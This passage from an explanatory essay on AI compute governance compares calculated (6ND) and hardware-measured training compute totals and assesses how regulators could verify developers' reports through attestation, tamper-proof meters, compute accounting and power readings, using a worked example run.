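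Existing thresholds also fit narrow totals better. To justify the 10^23 threshold, the Commission estimated the compute of eight models, six of them with 6ND. If regulators switched to counting executed operations without changing a threshold, they would in effect lower it. A model trained with full recomputation would reach 10^25 executed operations when its 6ND total was 7.5 × 10^24.

This argument is weaker for experiments than for recomputation. The Commission accepts that experiments can improve a model through what people learn from them, and a company that spends heavily on experiments may well get a more capable model from the same final run. Leaving them out is mainly a practical choice, because nobody knows how to divide the benefit among models.

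The case for a broad count is that every exclusion depends on someone's judgement. Under the Commission's rule on experiments, a developer has to decide whether a run contributed anything beyond lessons for its staff, and an auditor has to reconstruct that decision later. An auditor who counts everything only has to identify the project's jobs and read their counters. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers with an incentive to make a model's training compute look low will find creative ways to use narrow definitions.

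But Casper and colleagues' own rules still require judgement. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if it doesn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques are often hard to separate from those that improve capabilities. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require a justification that an auditor could check.

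Erben and colleagues would also reduce the work of counting by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together made up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. In the example, padding and repeated steps would fall well below that limit. But under this rule, a company could be 20% over a threshold because of operations it hadn't tracked.

Casper and colleagues' most useful proposal may be the itemised report, in which a developer lists each activity's purpose, its compute and the reasons for any exemption. If the report also listed recomputation and padding separately from other compute, a regulator could calculate a narrow or a broad total from it, and could change the rule later without asking for new figures. Casper and colleagues concede that detailed reports would burden companies and could expose sensitive information.

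## Which total is harder to falsify, and what comparing them adds

An itemised report helps a regulator only if its figures are true. A developer who wants to avoid extra obligations has a reason to report a low total, and a state that has agreed to limit its training has a stronger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the UK and found that all three rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way of checking them.

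### What each total depends on

The developer supplies the inputs to a calculated total. For 6ND, these are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. For a compiler or framework counter, they are the program and any operation counts the developer has entered by hand, such as the estimate for a custom attention kernel. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but if the inputs are false, they will get the same false total.

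Some inputs are easier to check than others. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters. The weights don't show how many tokens the developer trained on, so checking that number requires seeing the training records or re-running part of the training.

Erben and colleagues suggest a rough check that doesn't require confidential information. Models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks, so a regulator could estimate a model's compute from its scores and investigate any model that does unusually well for its reported total. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given score, and distillation lets a small model benefit from a larger one's training. An unusually high score therefore justifies further questions but isn't evidence of a particular total.

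On-chip counters don't use a description of the model, so declaring fewer parameters doesn't change their readings. This let Pedersen and colleagues catch a formula that overstated a model's compute threefold. But a reading passes through the chip's firmware, the driver, the monitoring software and the operator's records before anyone outside the company sees it. Ansari considers Nvidia's existing counters weak against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware interfaces can access them.

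The chip maker's figures may also need checking. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a chip maker could collude with a developer from the same country. They suggest an inspector could estimate a chip's peak rate by comparing it with a known chip, or by removing its layers and scanning the circuits.

| Input | Total it affects | Who controls it | How an outsider could check it |
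|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Calculated | Developer | Inspect the weights |
| Training tokens | Calculated | Developer | Inspect the logs and re-run some steps |
| Program and hand-entered costs | Calculated | Developer | Read the code and run it under a hardware counter |
| Counters and firmware | Measured | Chip maker | Examine sample chips and check the firmware's signature |
| Driver and monitoring software | Measured | Operator of the chips | Require signed readings or install separate sensors |
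| Number of chips and hours | Measured | Operator of the chips | Check bills, inspect the site or meter its power |
| Number format | Measured, if it relies on busy cycles | Developer | Read the code or use a separate counter for each format |

A measured total is harder to falsify if someone other than the developer operates the chips. A cloud company keeps its own records of chips, hours and network traffic for billing and maintenance, and a false report would have to match them. A developer that owns the data centre controls the inputs to both totals, but falsifying the measured one probably still takes more work. The developer can falsify the calculated total, 6ND, by changing one number, whereas weeks of false readings from 10,000 chips would have to be consistent with each other, the job records and the electricity bill.

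This ranking rests on argument rather than on a test in which one team tried to falsify both totals for the same run. Ansari's paper is a literature review. Baker and colleagues based their assessment on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and they say that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or stress-tested.

Chip-hours give an upper limit on training compute that depends on neither a FLOP formula nor a counter. An H100 running at its full BF16 peak does 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a developer that used fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have done 10^25 FLOP in BF16, whatever its model or software. In FP8, the minimum is 1.4 million H100-hours.

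This would show from bills alone that many smaller developers stayed below the EU's threshold, but it would not show that for the 100-billion-parameter example run. Excluding its abandoned branch, that run used 10,000 H100s for 37 days, or 8.9 million chip-hours. Its upper limit is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold.

### Under-reporting a run and hiding one

Erben and colleagues distinguish between a developer who reports too little compute for a known model and one who doesn't report a large run at all. Comparing a calculated total with a measured one can help only with under-reporting, because a hidden run has no declared total to compare.

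If a developer hides a training run on chips that an inspector already knows about, the chips' hours and power use will exceed what its declared work needs. But if it uses undeclared chips, even a perfect meter in every known data centre would miss the run.

Finding undeclared chips is a different task from counting operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could identify their large customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators could keep a map of large clusters. Baker and colleagues also suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards. They note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation.

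A map of clusters needs a sensible cutoff for cluster size. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about the peak of 100,000 H100s in BF16. The example run uses a tenth as many, so a developer could train a model near the EU's threshold in five or six weeks on a cluster too small to report under that order.

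The number of chips a company owns is weak evidence of how much compute it used to train any one model. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. A company that has them could therefore have trained a model above the threshold, but only records of what the chips did could show whether it had.

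Cloud companies hold some of those records, but a regulator may struggle to get them. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either to get help from other governments or to enforce its law abroad. The researchers suggest that a developer could voluntarily request the data from its cloud company and submit it as proof. This gives little assurance when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer spreads its work over several providers.

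### What attestation would add

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or readings. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts, as Ansari describes. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture, the chip checks its firmware's signature when it starts, and it can produce a signed report for a protected part of the CPU to verify. Such a report can show that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but that doesn't establish how many operations the chip has done.

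An attested total would also require the chip to sign its counter readings. The driver and the operator's software could still pass the readings on but couldn't alter one without invalidating the signature. The outsider would then have to trust the chip and its firmware, but not the rest of the reporting path.

A signature proves that a reading is authentic but doesn't show whether other readings are missing. Baker and colleagues make this distinction for signed records of what a chip ran. They think a chip that runs only approved firmware could be made to produce a record of every job, so that an operator couldn't delete a record or decline to create one. Signing a running total would also help, because each new reading would include the work counted in any missing earlier ones. The inspector would still need a full list of the chips.

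Attestation also wouldn't make clear what the total measures. Even when signed, a count of executed operations includes recomputation and padding, and a count of busy cycles doesn't identify the number format used.

### Protected meters in 2026

Ansari describes three ways to build a meter that the chip's owner can't easily tamper with. The cheapest adapts the counters that chips already have, but he considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator.

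Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works and can be renewed only with a signed licence. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or under 0.5%. The redundancy makes the system hard to disable, but the blocks are physically exposed, with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

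*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the third design, flexHEG, which encloses the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything outside the case, so it can inspect data and instructions passing in either direction. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything.

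This design could also solve a problem with ordinary counters, which don't record what the work was for. Each guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt for every intermediate result, recording how many FLOP went into it. The next processor to use the result would add its own FLOP and issue a new receipt. Together, the receipts would trace the finished weights back to their random starting values. If three devices contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the final receipt could give the total as 9 × 10^24, or just as "less than 10^25" to keep the exact figure private.

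The receipts cover only work whose results feed into the finished model, so they would leave out an abandoned branch or a step lost in a crash. That fits a narrow definition of training compute, such as the Frontier Model Forum's. Recomputation would need its own rule, since recomputed values also feed into the final weights.

Simply adding up receipts would count the same FLOP many times when many devices use the same intermediate result, because each device passes on the FLOP that went into it. Petrie and colleagues also list as an open problem how to stop compute from entering unrecorded, for example through data that looks like ordinary training data but took a lot of compute to produce. They expect that researchers can solve this.

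None of these designs is ready. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If work had started when he wrote, protected meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

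Some people expected faster progress on designs that leave the AI chip itself unchanged. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still rated flexHEG as needing research and development. He also points out that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose by sending all its traffic through a guarantee processor.

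Security may be the hardest problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It concludes that such mechanisms will need robust protection against physical attacks, possibly by states, and that this requires further research.

Baker and colleagues are sceptical of the protection in current chips. They cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying software. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

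Ansari thinks a meter need not be unbreakable if it shows when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do. That seems reasonable where inspectors can visit and the consequences of being caught are serious. It would be less useful for chips in a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

### Comparing a developer's two estimates

Until protected meters exist, regulators have to rely on information from developers. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring two estimates for each model, one from the hardware and one from the formula. If the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, or contradict other information from the developer, the regulator would treat this as evidence of non-compliance and could then ask for the inputs to both.

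Each estimate covers gaps in the other, and comparing them can expose honest mistakes, as it did on Nvidia's clusters. Requiring both also makes lying harder, because the two estimates in a false report have to agree.

But the comparison tests something only if the two estimates have different sources, and they don't if utilisation means MFU, as it does for Erben and colleagues. To keep N for parameters, let K be the number of chips in their hardware formula. H is still the peak rate, L the running time and U the utilisation. A developer that trains on D tokens in L seconds processes D/L tokens per second, so

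U = (6N × D/L) ÷ (K × H)

Substituting this into the hardware formula gives

C = K × H × L × U = K × H × L × (6N × D/L) ÷ (K × H) = 6ND

The number of chips, the peak rate and the running time all cancel out, so the two estimates will match whether or not N and D are correct.

If the developer of the example run declared 7.5 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, the formula would give 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 9.0 × 10^24. MFU would also halve, from 28.5% to 14.2%, so multiplying it by the number of chips, peak rate and time would again give 4.5 × 10^24. A regulator comparing the two totals would find that they match.

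The only sign of the false declaration is the low MFU of 14.2%. This is below the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues consider usual, so a regulator might ask about it. But Nvidia's nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%, so the low MFU doesn't prove the declaration false.

The comparison becomes a real test if U comes from counters. In the example, the counters record 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP without the abandoned branch, which is 1.4 times the honestly calculated total and 2.8 times the falsified one. Falsifying the total doubles the ratio but leaves it far below tenfold.

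A tenfold limit is very lenient. A developer could declare 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, for a run whose counters showed 9 × 10^25, and stay within that limit. Erben and colleagues have reason to allow a wide gap, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. The formula error on Nvidia's 288-GPU job produced a 2.1-fold gap without anyone trying to deceive, so a twofold or threefold gap should lead to questions rather than a penalty.

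A regulator could learn more by asking the developer to explain the gap item by item. For the whole example run, an honest developer's items add up to the 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP that the counters show. If the developer reported half the true token count but described the rest truthfully, the items would add up to only 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving nearly half of the chips' work unexplained.

Comparing the two totals would still miss small lies. In Nvidia's jobs on at least 768 GPUs, the average gap between formula and counters was up to 12%. A developer who trained a model with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9.9 × 10^24 would omit about 6%, which is within the usual gap. The comparison is therefore least useful for models near a threshold, where developers have the most to gain from a small understatement.

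Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the documents the regulator compares all come from the developer. To verify the compute directly, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

They also suggest that the regulator could make its own estimate from the energy used in training. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption but allows them to estimate it. If the developer calculated the energy from its chip-hours, the regulator could not use the comparison to check whether those chip-hours were accurate.

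### Compute accounting

A stronger approach is to ask the developer to account for everything the chips did. Scher and Thiergart suggest registries based on this idea, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. If verified jobs account for nearly all of a data centre's chip use, the inspector can rule out a prohibited run without knowing what the remaining chips were doing.

The inspector can verify a declared job by re-running randomly chosen pieces of it. The developer hands over copies of the model saved during training, along with the data and settings, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats a few steps from each copy. If the results approximately match the next copy, that piece of the record is probably genuine.

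Checking a training record by re-running pieces of it takes little compute because the developer doesn't know which pieces the inspector will choose. If a tenth of the record were false, the probability that 50 random pieces would all miss the false part is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With 100 steps in each piece, the inspector would re-run 5,000 steps, which is 0.5% of a million-step run.

A match isn't conclusive, though. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to construct a convincing record of training that never happened, so the inspector would need further tests. The match can also only be approximate, because chips don't always produce exactly the same results twice.

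Re-running would also give the inspector a trustworthy operation count. Baker and colleagues suggest applying a formula to the declared job or counting operations in the re-run pieces with a profiler or hardware counters. The inspector would control those counters in the trusted data centre, so the measured operation count per step wouldn't depend on the developer's reporting software. Multiplying it by the number of verified steps would give the total for the job.

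The inspector then has to compare these operations with the data centre's total use. One of Baker and colleagues' methods converts them into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

Here the inspector estimates the MFU from what similar jobs and clusters have achieved, without using the developer's own MFU. So although the calculation looks like Erben and colleagues' formula rearranged, it isn't circular.

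For the example run without its branch, the data centre used 8.9 million chip-hours and the declared total is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The result depends heavily on the assumed MFU:

| MFU the inspector assumes | Chip-hours accounted for | Chip-hours left over | FLOP possible in the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 million | 3.8 million | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 6.3 million | 2.6 million | 3.6 × 10^24 |
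| 30% | 8.4 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 × 10^24 |

The developer in this example is honest and has an MFU of 28.5%, but an inspector who assumes 50% would find enough chip time left over for a second large run. Assuming 30% removes the false alarm but creates a loophole. A developer that actually reached 50% would need only 5.1 million chip-hours for the declared run but get credit for 8.4 million, which would leave room for another 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

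Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high MFU so that efficient developers can't hide compute. To protect honest but inefficient developers, the inspector could base the assumption on what is achievable in practice and help them reach it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this has political downsides, because one government might end up improving a rival's training software.

An inspector can also compare operations instead of hours, by estimating how many the chips executed and allowing a fixed ratio of executed to declared operations. Recomputation makes that ratio hard to set. If it is 1, an honest developer that repeats the whole forward pass can't account for a quarter of its executed operations. Raising it to 4/3 allows for that recomputation, but then a developer that declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and recomputes nothing could execute another 3.0 × 10^24 unnoticed.

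Scher and Thiergart illustrate the same problem with the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Repeating the forward pass once would account for only two thirds of the difference, so the developer would have to explain the rest.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to stay within the allowed ratio. At the extreme, this would ban recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. Re-running the declared program in the trusted data centre could avoid the need for a ban, because counters there would measure how many operations each step executes. The inspector could then set a separate ratio for each job.

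Some claims, such as that a group of chips isn't being used for a large training run, can be checked without a compute total, so they avoid the slack in those totals. Large training runs need fast connections between thousands of chips, while a model can generate text on a much smaller group. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, with inspectors and cameras to make sure nobody changes the cables. The chips in such a group couldn't efficiently take part in a large run, however many operations they did. But training methods that need less communication could make the limits ineffective, and some legitimate work, such as generating video, might need faster connections.

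FlexHEG devices could do the accounting automatically. Petrie and colleagues propose combining the receipts from every job in a data centre to show that no job contributed to a prohibited run and that the jobs together used the full capacity. The devices could also certify when a chip was idle, which would reduce false alarms from low utilisation. The inspector would have to trust the devices instead of guessing an MFU.

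### Estimates from power readings

Compute accounting needs a total that the data centre's operator can't edit. Baker and colleagues therefore consider sensors outside the chip, such as power meters, which don't depend on its firmware or driver. Both sides could inspect the sensors beforehand and seal them in cases that would reveal tampering.

Counting chip-hours this way is fairly simple, since a meter on each server shows when it is working. Estimating operations is harder. It requires

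executed FLOP = energy used × FLOP per joule

with the energy added up over time, because the number of operations per joule changes with the work.

Suppose the chips in the example run drew 600 watts each on average. Over 37 days, 10,000 of them would use 5.3 gigawatt-hours, or 1.9 × 10^13 joules. They executed 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 660 billion FLOP per joule. If the inspector's figure for FLOP per joule were 20% too low, the estimated total would be 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and if it were 20% too high, the estimate would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

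Getting within 20% may not be easy. Baker and colleagues list many things that affect a chip's efficiency, including number format, memory traffic, clock speed, temperature and wear. Weather also matters a little, as when Meta's throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Measuring a whole building's power takes only a few power meters, but the total includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring it at each chip is more precise but may require redesigning the servers.

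Without the right calibration, the error can be far larger. In Enskat and Wiesner's experiments with power and MFU, an inspector who calibrated the meter at a batch size of 128 and assumed operations were proportional to power would have overstated compute at least tenfold at a batch size of one.

Those were small models, and nobody was trying to distort the readings. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from readings such as power and network traffic, but this was also under cooperative conditions, and there has been no systematic test against deliberate evasion. He adds that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training from such measurements at a cost of around 20%, which it could easily afford.

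One proposal is to calibrate the sensors on the developer's own work. An inspector would read the code while the data centre ran its usual approved jobs, and record the power and network patterns. Afterwards the inspector would need only the sensors, unless the patterns changed. The drawback is that the developer has to show its code at least once, and again after every major update.

Baker and colleagues accept that a power reading may never correspond to a single operation count. The same reading could correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or generating text. The developer would have to say which the chip was doing and produce the results of that work, so the inspector would again need to re-run part of it.
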